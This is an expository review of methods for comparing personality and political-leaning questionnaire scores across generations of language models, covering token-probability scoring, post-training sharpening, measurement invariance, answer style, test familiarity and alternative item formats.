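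Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran the largest comparison of scoring methods on survey questions. They had ten open-weight models answer four American and German political surveys as simulated respondents, and extracted 32 million answers using eight methods. The token-probability methods generally matched the real respondents' answers worst. Ahnert and colleagues recommend restricting the model's output to the valid options instead.

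How closely a model imitates voters doesn't show which method best captures the model's own disposition. The advantage was also much smaller on the one survey that used five-point rating scales than on questions about vote choice. Their consistency test is more relevant here. They presented each question with its options written out or labeled, in the original or reversed order, and measured how well the answers agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted output and 0.76 with classified free text.

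Token probabilities do much better when the reply format is tightly controlled. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* asked for only a number in a fixed format and sampled 30 answers per item at temperature 1. For the seven models with available token probabilities, the average sampled answer correlated at 0.999 with the expected score computed from those probabilities. A correlation can't detect a constant offset, but in theory the two should agree. The failures in the earlier studies therefore seem to come mostly from reading probabilities at the wrong place, rather than from using them at all.

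Whether the expected score is better than the most probable answer depends on the purpose. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had models judge the quality of texts and found that the expected score matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 comparisons. It captured slight preferences when the most probable scores were tied. But on a questionnaire, it can hide a split between high and low answers. The older model in the example has an expected score of 3.20, close to neutral, but would answer 3 only 5% of the time.

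Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, object to interpreting token probabilities as probabilities of events in the world, because different training phases and uses of a model call for different output distributions, so it is unclear what a probability of 0.30 represents. They recommend asking the model to state probabilities in its answer. The evidence for this is mixed. In Ahnert and colleagues' study, stated distributions matched groups of voters well. But when Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini rate 96,800 research articles, asking for percentages made the scores substantially worse, while weighting the scores by token probabilities made them slightly better. On a personality questionnaire, stated probabilities would also be another self-description, open to the same influences as the ratings.

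### Sharper probabilities in newer models

Post-training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, and all 15 chose random numbers less evenly after post-training. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the post-trained Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of essentially 1 if its reply began with "Answer: ".

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) followed the change through the stages of OLMo 2's post-training. They asked each version to choose among options with given probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and measured the share of its answers that would have to change to match those probabilities. The share rose from 24% for the base model to 32%, 41% and 44% after the three successive stages. In another model family, further training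 on text without instructions had no such effect. They also had GPT-4o answer opinion questions as various Americans. For 57% of the combinations of person and question, it gave the same answer in all 50 attempts at temperature 1.

Recent models can be even more concentrated at the start of a reply. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how models begin their solutions to math problems. The most likely first token had an average probability of 0.974 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.995 in the post-trained Gemma 4 31B, whose base model spread its probability more widely. Forcing Gemma to start with its 20th most likely token left its accuracy at about 97%, so the high probability of the first token indicated little about the solution. If a model began its questionnaire answers with a word other than an answer option as consistently as Gemma began its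 solutions, all five options would share at most 0.005 of the probability, and renormalizing would compute the score from this remainder alone.

Even when the first token is the answer, sharpening can change an expected score. Raising each of the older model's five probabilities to the 18th power and renormalizing keeps the options in the same order, but it gives option 4 a probability of 0.94 and raises the expected score from 3.20 to 3.83. That is nearly all of the 0.68-point gain in the example. An exponent of 18 is plausible, since Jang and colleagues calculated that undoing the concentration in one of their GPT-4o tests would take a temperature of about 17, far above OpenAI's maximum of 2.

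Sharpening alone can't explain the change in the example, because the older model gave 1 a higher probability than 5 and the newer one reverses that order. Researchers can see this only if they publish the probabilities of all the options along with the score.

Sharpening moves the expected score toward the model's most probable option. If a model favors the desirable answer on most items, a sharper successor will seem more agreeable and less neurotic even if it ranks the options the same way. The average of sampled answers shifts too, but the most probable answer stays the same. Repeated answers also become more alike, so the newer model looks more reliable. Researchers can test for sharpening by comparing both the most probable answer and the expected score across the two generations. If only the expected score has moved, the newer model may just be more certain.

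### Breaks in a time series

Researchers can't always use the same procedure for every generation of models, because many companies don't reveal token probabilities. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) could not get them for Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 or Mistral Large, and sampled 23 answers per question from the last two instead. In the study with the fixed number format, token probabilities were available for only seven of the 25 newer models, and for none of the Claude or Gemini models. Even within one generation of OpenAI models, they were available for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but not for GPT-5.4 Mini.

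Access to token probabilities can also be partial. Thelwall and Yang could see only the five most probable tokens, and Ahnert and colleagues give OpenAI's limit as 20. An answer option missing from the list is treated as having zero probability. This hardly matters if the listed options have nearly all the probability, but if the reply starts with some other word, every option may be missing.

Changing the scoring procedure partway through a series can by itself create a difference between models. If a researcher uses the expected score for the older model in the example and the most probable answer for the newer one, the score rises from 3.20 to 4, which is more than it would rise if either procedure were used for both models. Averages of sampled answers are the safer choice for a long series because they are available for every model. A researcher who has to switch can score at least one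 model both ways and report the gap.

First-token scoring also fails for models that reason before they answer. When Ansari used Qwen3-0.6B with its default settings, the first token was a marker that opens the reasoning, with a probability of 0.99965. The valid answers had a combined probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so first-token scores would have been meaningless. Ansari turned the reasoning off, which makes the scoring usable again but tests the model in a mode that users may not see.

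Ahnert and colleagues instead scored the first token after the reasoning. That token's probabilities depend on what the model has just written, so they describe one line of reasoning rather than the model's overall tendency. The overall probability of an option is

P(option) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(option, given that reasoning)

over all the reasoning the model might produce. Suppose a model reasons its way to 4 in 60% of runs and to 2 in the other 40%, and is certain each time. Its expected score is 3.2, but any single run gives exactly 4 or 2. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured this narrowing in GPT-4o's ratings of texts. A brief explanation before the rating cut the average standard deviation of its scores from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale's range on one benchmark. Researchers therefore have to sample many complete replies from a reasoning model, even if they can see its probabilities.

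Turning reasoning on can even reverse the direction of a change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that further training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's math test score by 16.7 points when it answered directly, but left it 23.6 points below its starting point with reasoning on. Nobody seems to have published such a reversal for a personality questionnaire, and the risk is easy to avoid when both model generations allow both modes. If the newer model always reasons, its scores can't be compared directly with those of an older model that never did.

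## When scores from two model generations can be compared

Even with an identical procedure, two models' scores may not be comparable, because the same answer can reflect a different level of disposition in each. Psychologists meet this problem when they compare groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the standard theory to language models. They write the answer to item i as

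Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the respondent's disposition and εᵢ is noise. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the disposition, and the intercept αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is 0.

Measurement invariance, as the psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993, requires that

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level of disposition y and every group g, where F is the distribution of answers. Here, a group is a version of a model. Once we know a model's disposition, knowing its version should tell us nothing more about its answers.

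Researchers usually test for invariance in steps, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be equal | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The scores summarize different things |
| Metric | Loadings | A one-point difference reflects more disposition in one version than in the other |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Equal dispositions yield different scores |

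At each step, researchers check whether the stricter model fits the data much worse. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of people's problematic AI use, applies a common rule that accepts the stricter model if a fit index (CFI) falls by no more than 0.010 and an error index (RMSEA) rises by no more than 0.015.

Comparing average scores requires scalar invariance. For rating scales, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends testing thresholds instead of intercepts. A threshold is the point at which a respondent switches from one option to the next, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

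The table shows an older model's expected answer to one item and three ways in which the answer of a newer version could rise.

| Version | Intercept | Loading | Disposition | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Newer, stronger disposition | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Newer, higher intercept | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Newer, higher loading | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

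A researcher sees only the last column, where the three newer versions look the same. Using more items doesn't solve the problem. If bars stand for averages over a scale's rescored items, and 0 and 1 for the older and newer version, the change in score is

ΔS = (ᾱ₁ − ᾱ₀) + (λ̄₁ − λ̄₀)ξ₀ + λ̄₁(ξ₁ − ξ₀)

and only the last term reflects a changed disposition. On a balanced scale, agreement bias cancels out of the average intercept, but socially desirable answering doesn't.

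### One respondent or many

Psychologists check for invariance by estimating the loadings and intercepts in each group. The loading is

λᵢ = Cov(Xᵢ, ξ) / Var(ξ)

so they need respondents who differ in disposition. A single model in its default state has only one value of ξ. Its variance is zero, which leaves the loading undefined.

Some researchers create variation by running one model many times. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, 100 times at temperature 1 and analyzed the runs as if they were 100 people. The item "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a human sample. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explains about 6% of the variation in GPT-4's answers to the item and 36% in people's. Sühr and colleagues conclude that this item can't measure the personality of language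 models.

The loading is weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-4's disposition doesn't change from run to run, and its answers differ because of chance in sampling, so even an item that measures the disposition well should have a low loading. Sühr and colleagues also had to drop 18 items because GPT-4 answered them identically every time, although those answers may be the most dependable evidence about it. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but their earlier test with invented characters did not show invariance with people either.

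Digital twins, which are models that imitate particular people, offer more meaningful variation because the people differ. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared BFI-44 loadings between models that received the same kind of information about the people they imitated. In pairs such as DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, 15 to 22 of the 44 items had significantly different loadings. These models come from different developers, so two generations from one developer may be more alike. The comparison also covers only how models portray people, not how they answer by default.

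Loadings can change within a model family too. *Evaluating the Psychological Reasoning of Large Language Models with Psychometric Validities* (2026) found consistently higher loadings in newer GPT and Llama models than in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and interprets this as better validity. Each newer model's scores may be more valid on their own, but the change in loadings makes them harder to compare with the older model's scores, because a one-point difference no longer reflects the same difference in disposition.

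Another option is to treat each model as one respondent, as Meyer and colleagues did with 56 models. Researchers could then test for invariance between groups such as the models of 2024 and those of 2026. But nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few pre-trained ones, so there are far fewer independent respondents. Even if invariance held between the two cohorts, it might not hold between one GPT model and its successor.

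*A validity-guided workflow* treats a comparison of model versions as a question of stability, which researchers can answer by varying the prompts. This approach is enough to show that a new version answers differently. A claim that the new version has become more agreeable must meet a stricter standard, because it concerns the trait underlying the answers.

### From a changed score to a changed disposition

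The inference from a changed score to a changed disposition has four premises:

1. The score changed by more than random variation.
2. The researchers used the same procedure for both versions.
3. Familiarity and answer style affected both scores equally.
4. The inventory measures the same disposition in both versions.

Familiarity and answer style could fall under the last premise, since both affect scores by changing intercepts or thresholds. Keeping them separate is useful because researchers can test for them directly.

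### More than random variation

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass Test 100 times each. The test has an economic axis and a social axis, both scored from −10 to 10, with negative scores indicating left-wing economic views and libertarian social views. The average economic score was −6.59 for GPT-3.5 and −5.40 for GPT-4, and the average social score was −6.07 for GPT-3.5 and −4.73 for GPT-4. The economic scores had standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.43 across runs, so the difference of 1.19 between the averages has a standard error of 0.09. That difference is highly statistically significant, although Weber and colleagues call the reduction in bias negligible.

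They treated the runs as independent observations. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which had models classify the states of users in conversations, instead treats repeated runs as replications of a single measurement. The right treatment depends on the claim. If the claim is about one version's answers to one prompt, 100 runs are 100 useful observations. If it is about how that version answers in general, they count as one observation, because they all share the same instructions. If the claim is that newer models are less left-wing, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only one pair of models, no matter how many times each is run.

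Röttger and colleagues obtained ten economic scores for GPT-3.5 with different wordings. Weber and colleagues found a score 3.4 points further left than the leftmost of these, a gap nearly three times the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The two teams may have tested different snapshots of GPT-3.5, but the gap still shows how much scores can vary within one generation.

The remedy is to spread the runs over many wordings. If scores vary between wordings with standard deviation s_w and between runs with standard deviation s_r, the standard error for w wordings with r runs each is

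√(s_w² / w + s_r² / (w × r))

Suppose the standard deviation of a model's scores is 0.3 between wordings (s_w) and 0.4 between runs of the same wording (s_r). The standard error of the mean score is then 0.30 with 100 runs of one wording, but 0.10 with ten runs of each of ten wordings.

A researcher also needs to know how much an unchanged model's score varies over time. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models personality and political questionnaires on two dates, with the same prompts and settings. Agreement between the two dates was higher for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini, and it also varied by questionnaire and trait. They based personality profiles only on scales with at least fair agreement, and these profiles were mostly socially desirable.

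Four of the seven models were successive OpenAI models: GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Since GPT-4's answers were less consistent than GPT-4o's, a time series of these models' scores would need a different margin of error at each point. Testing on two dates also can't distinguish noise from unannounced updates, because either could change a model's answers.

*The Moving Target*, an audit of trustworthiness rather than personality, checks whether scores differ between model generations by more than chance alone would produce. It covers three successive generations in each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), using five benchmarks with three prompt templates each. The resulting 180 evaluations average 200 decisions each. If two equally trustworthy models each passed half of 200 independent decisions on average, their scores would typically differ by about 4 percentage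 points by chance. The average difference between neighboring generations was well above the audit's own estimate of chance differences, and remained so when the researchers left out any one benchmark or model family. A questionnaire study could use the same design.

### The same procedure

Researchers can't test a model after its developer has withdrawn it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that researchers studying how a chatbot's answers affected an election can't recover those answers afterward, and recommends testing chatbots daily or weekly.

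In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) gave questionnaires to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 under several prompts. They requested each model by a dated identifier so that they knew which version they were testing, which addresses part of the problem of comparing generations. They also checked how sensitive the results were to how they assigned roles. Across 4,000 generated answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, but their personality profiles were still of the kind associated with progressive views.

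A Peking University study, *Turning right?*, shows why the exact version matters. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that the researchers repeated the Political Compass Test more than 3,000 times. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed in the libertarian left but shifted significantly to the right over time. The researchers suggest different training data, interactions with users, and updates to the chatbot as possible causes.

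Interactions with users can change a model's weights only if the developer uses those interactions in further training. If a frozen snapshot appears to move right, the cause is more likely to be the instructions, the settings or the software around it. If the snapshot was replaced between tests, the study compared two models. Repeating the test many times doesn't help distinguish these cases. If 3,000 runs varied as much as those of GPT-3.5 in the study by Weber and colleagues, the standard error would be 0.014, but any bias in the procedure would remain.

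The order of questionnaires is also part of the procedure. When GPT-3.5 took a Big Five questionnaire before the Political Compass Test, runs with higher agreeableness scores scored further left on the economic axis (correlation −0.35). When Weber and colleagues reversed the order, neither agreeableness nor openness correlated significantly with political position. Someone who changed the order between generations could mistake its effect for a change in how a model's personality relates to its politics.

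The test language can also affect the comparison. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) point out in *Same Model, Different Politics?* that studies of political drift usually assume it doesn't. They tested this assumption using the Political Compass in English and Spanish across three model generations. A general change in political disposition is a poor explanation for a shift that appears in only one language.

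The best way to make scores comparable is to keep old models available and run both versions at the same time with the same code. This is easy with open weights, and possible with commercial models until the developer withdraws them. Identical settings can still affect the two versions differently, since an instruction to pick an option may change the answers of one and not the other.

### Equal familiarity and answer style

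Model generations differ in how familiar they are with published inventories, as Han and colleagues found, and in how strongly they tend toward socially desirable answers. Answer style can also change in ways that balanced keying doesn't correct. In the political test by Weber and colleagues, GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%, though both agreed, strongly or not, 37% of the time.

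This change in style could explain the apparent move toward the center. Suppose an ordinary answer counts as one step from neutral and a strong one as three, as on an evenly spaced four-point scale. The average distance from neutral is then 0.69 + 0.31 × 3 = 1.62 for GPT-3.5 and 0.97 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.06 for GPT-4. If both models took the same side on every statement and spread their strong answers evenly, GPT-4's score would be 35% closer to the center. GPT-4's actual scores were 18% closer on the economic axis and 22% closer on the social axis.

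The estimate is rough because the Political Compass uses its own weights and the percentages include runs in which the models played assigned political roles. But it means that the scores could be explained about equally well by GPT-4 being less left-wing or by it avoiding the word "strongly". Counting each answer only as agreement or disagreement would help separate these explanations, and the researchers have published the responses needed to do this.

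The same question applies to the newer comparison by Aksoy and colleagues. Using several prompts protects against the effects of any one wording, but not against a tendency to choose milder options under every prompt.

The personality results of Weber and colleagues follow a similar pattern, except for neuroticism. On a 50-item IPIP questionnaire, GPT-4 never chose either extreme option, and its scores for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness fell from between 81% and 85% to about 75%. Milder answers could explain those drops, but neuroticism rose from 47% to 67%, and milder answers alone can't move a score across the middle of the scale. Whether the rise means GPT-4 was more anxious depends on the direction of scoring, because IPIP's own key gives high scores to emotional stability.

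Data from Meyer and colleagues suggest that correcting for answer style requires measuring it separately for each model version and each inventory. The tendency toward high or low answers was fairly stable within one type of test, but it was stronger on risk measures than on personality measures (0.51 against 0.30). Among open-weight models, it declined only weakly with size, and the decline was not statistically significant for any trait.

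Avoiding published inventories removes most of the concern about familiarity. *Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study, put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The questions came from real regulatory changes, so the models could not have learned a scoring key for them. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more on some topics and in some models than in others. The shifts often coincided with new model releases.

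Weekly testing strengthens this design because it shows how much answers vary while the version stays the same. A sudden change at a release is most likely due to the new version. Slow drift is harder to interpret, since the facts behind a policy question can change over 36 weeks.

A change in answer style could still explain the apparent shift to the right, because the models also hedged more over time. Suppose 30 of 100 answers lean left (scored −1), 10 lean right (+1) and 60 are neutral (0), for an average of −0.20. If half of the answers on each side become neutral in a new version, 15 lean left and 5 lean right, and the average rises to −0.10. The model seems to have moved right although no answer has changed sides. Reporting the counts would distinguish the two explanations, because hedging reduces the number of right-leaning answers, while a real move to the right should increase it.

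OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also reports a change: GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than the company's earlier models on OpenAI's own test. It criticizes multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass as too narrow. Together with the other studies, this makes it likely that newer ChatGPT models express political leanings less strongly. It is much less clear that their leanings have changed. More hedging and more frequent refusals are real changes in behavior, but neither is a move to the right.

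### The same disposition in both versions

Even if familiarity and answer style affect both versions' scores equally, the items may relate differently to the disposition being measured in each version. Sühr and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on law would raise its average score, but that would not mean its general intelligence had risen. Similarly, a developer might train a new version to deny that it attends parties. Its extraversion score would fall, even if it was as talkative as before.

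Two versions are enough for a partial check. If only the disposition changed, each rescored item should change in proportion to its loading:

Xᵢ₁ − Xᵢ₀ = λᵢ(ξ₁ − ξ₀), apart from noise

Suppose a ten-item extraversion score rises by 0.4 from one model version to the next. If every item rose by about 0.4, this fits a change in the disposition. If two items about parties rose by 2 points each and the other eight stayed the same, the new version probably responds differently to statements about parties. Comparing item-level changes can't detect an influence that shifts all items equally, so it has to be combined with tests for socially desirable answering.

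Sühr and colleagues note that machine learning researchers, unlike psychologists, can change a subject's training and observe the effect on its score. A team could train several copies of each version to be more or less talkative, measure how talkative they are in conversation, and use the results to estimate each item's loading and intercept. The copies would provide the variation in disposition that a single model lacks. The experiment would require access to the weights or a fine-tuning service, and the training might also change how the copies answer questionnaires.

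A more fundamental objection is that models may not have what the inventory measures. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that none was fully met. This is a good reason not to say that a model has a personality in the human sense. But a model can have dispositions without one, and it can still become more talkative or more deferential.

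### Evidence from 244 models

The same team tested the Big Five on a much larger scale in *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026). They first assessed five inventories for content validity, which is how well the items represent the trait in the intended respondents. Items written for people were not valid enough for language models, but items adapted to models could be. The team then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families.

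Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. If the total standard deviation were 1 point, the standard deviation between models would be √0.03 ≈ 0.17 points, and two models picked at random would differ by about 0.2 points on average. A different prompt or answer style can easily produce a gap of that size. One model family could still change much more than the average, but a large jump between two generations is a reason to check the procedure first.

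The five traits also weren't clearly distinct from one another, although in people they largely are. Four of them had correlations of at least 0.92, so any two of those four shared about 85% of their variance or more. When traits overlap this much, changes in four of them aren't four independent pieces of evidence. If the traits overlap as much in the inventories that Cadei and Internò pooled, the rise in agreeableness and conscientiousness and the fall in neuroticism that they reported may all be one change.

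This failure concerns the comparison between models and people, so two generations of models might still be comparable with each other. An inventory could measure the same single quality in both generations, perhaps a general tendency to give favorable self-descriptions. A change in the score would then be a real change in that quality, but calling it "agreeableness" would be misleading, since findings about agreeable people might not apply. Researchers who can't establish that the inventory measures the same quality in both generations can still report that the new version answers a fixed questionnaire differently under a fixed procedure.

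Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the results suggest that post-training systematically moves scores toward socially desirable traits. Two generations may therefore differ because the developer post-trained the newer one more heavily or differently. If the two base models score alike on the same inventory but their post-trained versions don't, the difference came from post-training.

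## What paraphrased, forced-choice and new items achieve

Researchers who suspect that familiarity or answer style has affected a score can reword the items, write new ones or change the task. No remedy deals with every influence, and most create new problems.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased items | Memory of the exact wording | Knowledge of what an item measures and which answer looks good | Rewording can itself change answers |
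| New items on the same rating scale | Memory of the items | Answer style, desirable answers, beliefs about AI assistants | Needs careful matching, and the items age |
| Scenarios | Most refusals | Order effects, obviously good choices | Needs many items |
| Choice between equally desirable statements | Agreement bias, much desirable answering | Familiarity, position preference | Misses changes that all traits share |
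| New projective tasks | Memory of the pictures, obvious questions | The recognizable kind of test | Another model has to score the replies |

### Rewording the items

Paraphrasing is the easiest remedy. A researcher might replace "Keep in the background" with "Stay out of the spotlight", so that a memorized answer to the original sentence no longer applies. But the model can still infer that the statement counts against extraversion, and in the Salecha study rewording did little to reduce the shift toward desirable answers.

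Paraphrasing can change a score for reasons other than memorization. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how reliably models answer reworded benchmark questions, reports that models sometimes answer the original correctly and fail on a paraphrase, but often do the opposite. Memorization would explain only the first pattern. Personality items have no correct answers, so the equivalent check is whether paraphrasing shifts answers in a consistent direction, since sensitivity to wording alone should move some answers up and others down.

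Models' answers can be very sensitive to the wording of questions and the order of answer options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier test of an anxiety questionnaire that used alternative wordings and shuffled the answer options. Only 6 of the 12 models were acceptably reliable.

Paraphrasing items also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the rest may affect answers more than item wording does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI-44 and SD-3 to 13 open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and each model played five characters. For every character, they used five versions each of the character description, the task instruction, the item and the option symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V), all meant to be equivalent. They measured how far the answer probabilities moved along the rating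 scale, where moving all the probability from 3 to 4 is a distance of 1.

On the BFI-44, two equivalent prompts gave answers that differed by 0.50 to 1.05 scale points on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option symbols had more effect than paraphrasing the item. A researcher who averages over a hundred paraphrases but uses only one instruction may therefore miss the larger source of variation. Paraphrasing may matter more in larger models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was unusually sensitive to item wording, unlike smaller Qwen3 models, and Tosato and colleagues found that paraphrasing added to the variation only in larger models.

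### Published items against new ones

A researcher can test familiarity directly by giving two generations of a model both the published items and new items that measure the same trait. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a personality questionnaire, so the scores in the table are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
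| Matched new items | 3.5 | 3.7 | +0.2 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |

If P is the score on published items and N the score on new ones, the part of the change that is specific to the published items is

(P₁ − P₀) − (N₁ − N₀) = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4

Two thirds of the apparent rise therefore doesn't appear on the new items. The older model's scores on the two sets differ by 0.1, and the new items may just be slightly harder to agree with. A constant difference like this cancels out when the rises are compared.

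Familiarity is the natural explanation for the 0.4 points only if scores on the two sets are equally sensitive to the trait. If scores on the published items were twice as sensitive, a real change in disposition could raise them by 0.4 and scores on the new items by 0.2, without any familiarity. The answers that raise the score must also be equally flattering in both sets. Otherwise, a growing tendency to give flattering answers would raise scores on one set more than the other, and the researcher would mistake this for familiarity too.

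The new items must also be absent from the models' training data. If the newer model had trained on them and its score on them had risen by 0.4 points instead of 0.2, the calculated effect of familiarity with the published items would be only 0.2 points.

Agreement bias, socially desirable answering or learned beliefs about AI assistants can raise scores on both sets, so the 0.2-point increase they share may not reflect a change in disposition either.

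The test needs more items than a typical scale has. Suppose the change from one generation to the next varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten items in each set, the standard error of the result is √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.22, so a result of 0.4 would fall just short of statistical significance. With 40 items in each set, the standard error is 0.11.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, show how such a comparison works when researchers know what a model has seen. They analyzed answers to four ability benchmarks in their original wording, in paraphrase and in newly written equivalents. Some answers came from Llama 2 models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. For each model, Xiao and Cheng subtracted accuracy on the paraphrased questions from accuracy on the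 originals, then subtracted the same difference for the base model without that training.

Training on the original test questions gave models an advantage of 18.7 percentage points on the original wording over the paraphrases, while training only on legitimate practice questions gave −1.2 points. Both figures subtract the base model's own difference between the two wordings. This was essential because on one benchmark, HellaSwag, the paraphrases were harder, and even models that had not trained on the test questions did about 21 points better on the originals.

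The paraphrase check failed to flag models that had trained on the paraphrases, because they had no advantage on the original wording (−9.1 points). But these models scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions, so new questions can reveal familiarity that paraphrases miss.

Among 47 public models, including Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 models, the typical advantage on the original wording was zero, and it rarely exceeded 3.5 points. This is a reason not to assume that familiarity explains every rise in a questionnaire score. But the comparison is limited because the models are old, a correct answer is something definite to memorize, and the paraphrase check can't detect broader knowledge of what a test measures.

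Xiao and Cheng also tried to compare models from before and after a benchmark's release, but for 9 of 11 benchmarks in one data set, every model was released after the benchmark. The problem is worse for established questionnaires such as the BFI, which dates from 1991 and predates every language model. For a clean comparison, researchers have to write new items or train a model without the old ones.

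### Scenarios in place of self-description

New items can have a model choose what to do in a particular situation instead of describing itself, as in TRAIT, the multiple-choice test that Tice and colleagues used. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) built TRAIT from the 71 items of the BFI-44 and SD-3. They used GPT-4 to expand these into 1,600 more specific descriptions and then write five scenarios for each, using situations from a large database of everyday events.

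The item "I'm outgoing and sociable", for example, led to a scenario about a person who walks to clear their mind, but whose walks become social instead of peaceful when they invite friends. The extraverted options are to keep the walks social or invite a friend to a mindfulness class, and the others are to walk alone or take up a quiet hobby.

Lee and colleagues compared TRAIT with the original questionnaires on GPT-3.5 and seven small open models. The table shows how often the models refused to answer and how often their answers changed when the researchers altered the prompt, the order of options or the wording.

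| | BFI-44 | TRAIT, Big Five | SD-3 | TRAIT, dark triad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, open reply | 53.9% | 3.1% | 45.7% | 3.3% |
| Refusals, multiple choice | 30.8% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Changed with the prompt | 37.2% | 31.6% | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Changed with option order | 62.0% | 33.5% | 66.5% | 28.2% |
| Changed with paraphrase | 22.9% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 16.8% |

The drop in refusals is the clearest gain, and it matters for comparing model generations because models tend to refuse particular items. Reordering the options also changed answers much less often, but it still changed a third of the Big Five answers. Paraphrasing changed the Big Five answers slightly more often in TRAIT than in the BFI-44, so scenarios did not make answers more stable under paraphrasing. The comparison also slightly favors TRAIT, since a model that answers at random changes its answer 80% of the time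 with the BFI-44's five options and 75% with TRAIT's four.

TRAIT compared GPT-3.5 with its successor, GPT-4, on items that were new at the time. GPT-4 scored 86 out of 100 on agreeableness and GPT-3.5 scored 72, a statistically significant difference. Memorized BFI-44 answers are unlikely to explain the gap. But GPT-4 also wrote the scenarios and their options, and may have written agreeable options that it was especially likely to choose.

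Scenarios can still make the desirable choice obvious. Two psychology professionals who checked 200 of the options could tell whether an option indicated a high or low level of the trait 97.5% of the time, and a capable model probably can too. GPT-4 scored 0 on psychopathy, so its successors could not score any better on this part of the test.

A scenario may also measure something different from the questionnaire item it came from. GPT-4 chose the extraverted option only 35% of the time, although its extraversion scores in the Salecha study were never below the midpoint. Recommending a quiet walk to someone who wants peace is weak evidence of whether the adviser is sociable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, rating-scale items and scenarios written for the same 12 characteristics ranked the models in unrelated ways (average correlation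 −0.07). Each characteristic had only five scenarios, so some of the disagreement may be noise. Still, researchers who want to test familiarity should keep the format of the published items when they write new ones, because if they also change the format, they can't tell which change affected the results.

A reliable scenario test also needs many scenarios, because a model's answers can vary between scenarios written for the same description. Lee and colleagues wrote five scenarios for each description, and models gave the same kind of answer to all five in 11.7% of cases for agreeableness and 61.2% for narcissism.

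### Choosing between equally desirable statements

In a forced-choice questionnaire, the respondent sees two or more statements and says which fits best. The respondent doesn't rate agreement with each statement, so agreement bias has no direct effect. If the statements are equally flattering, the respondent can't look good by picking one over another.

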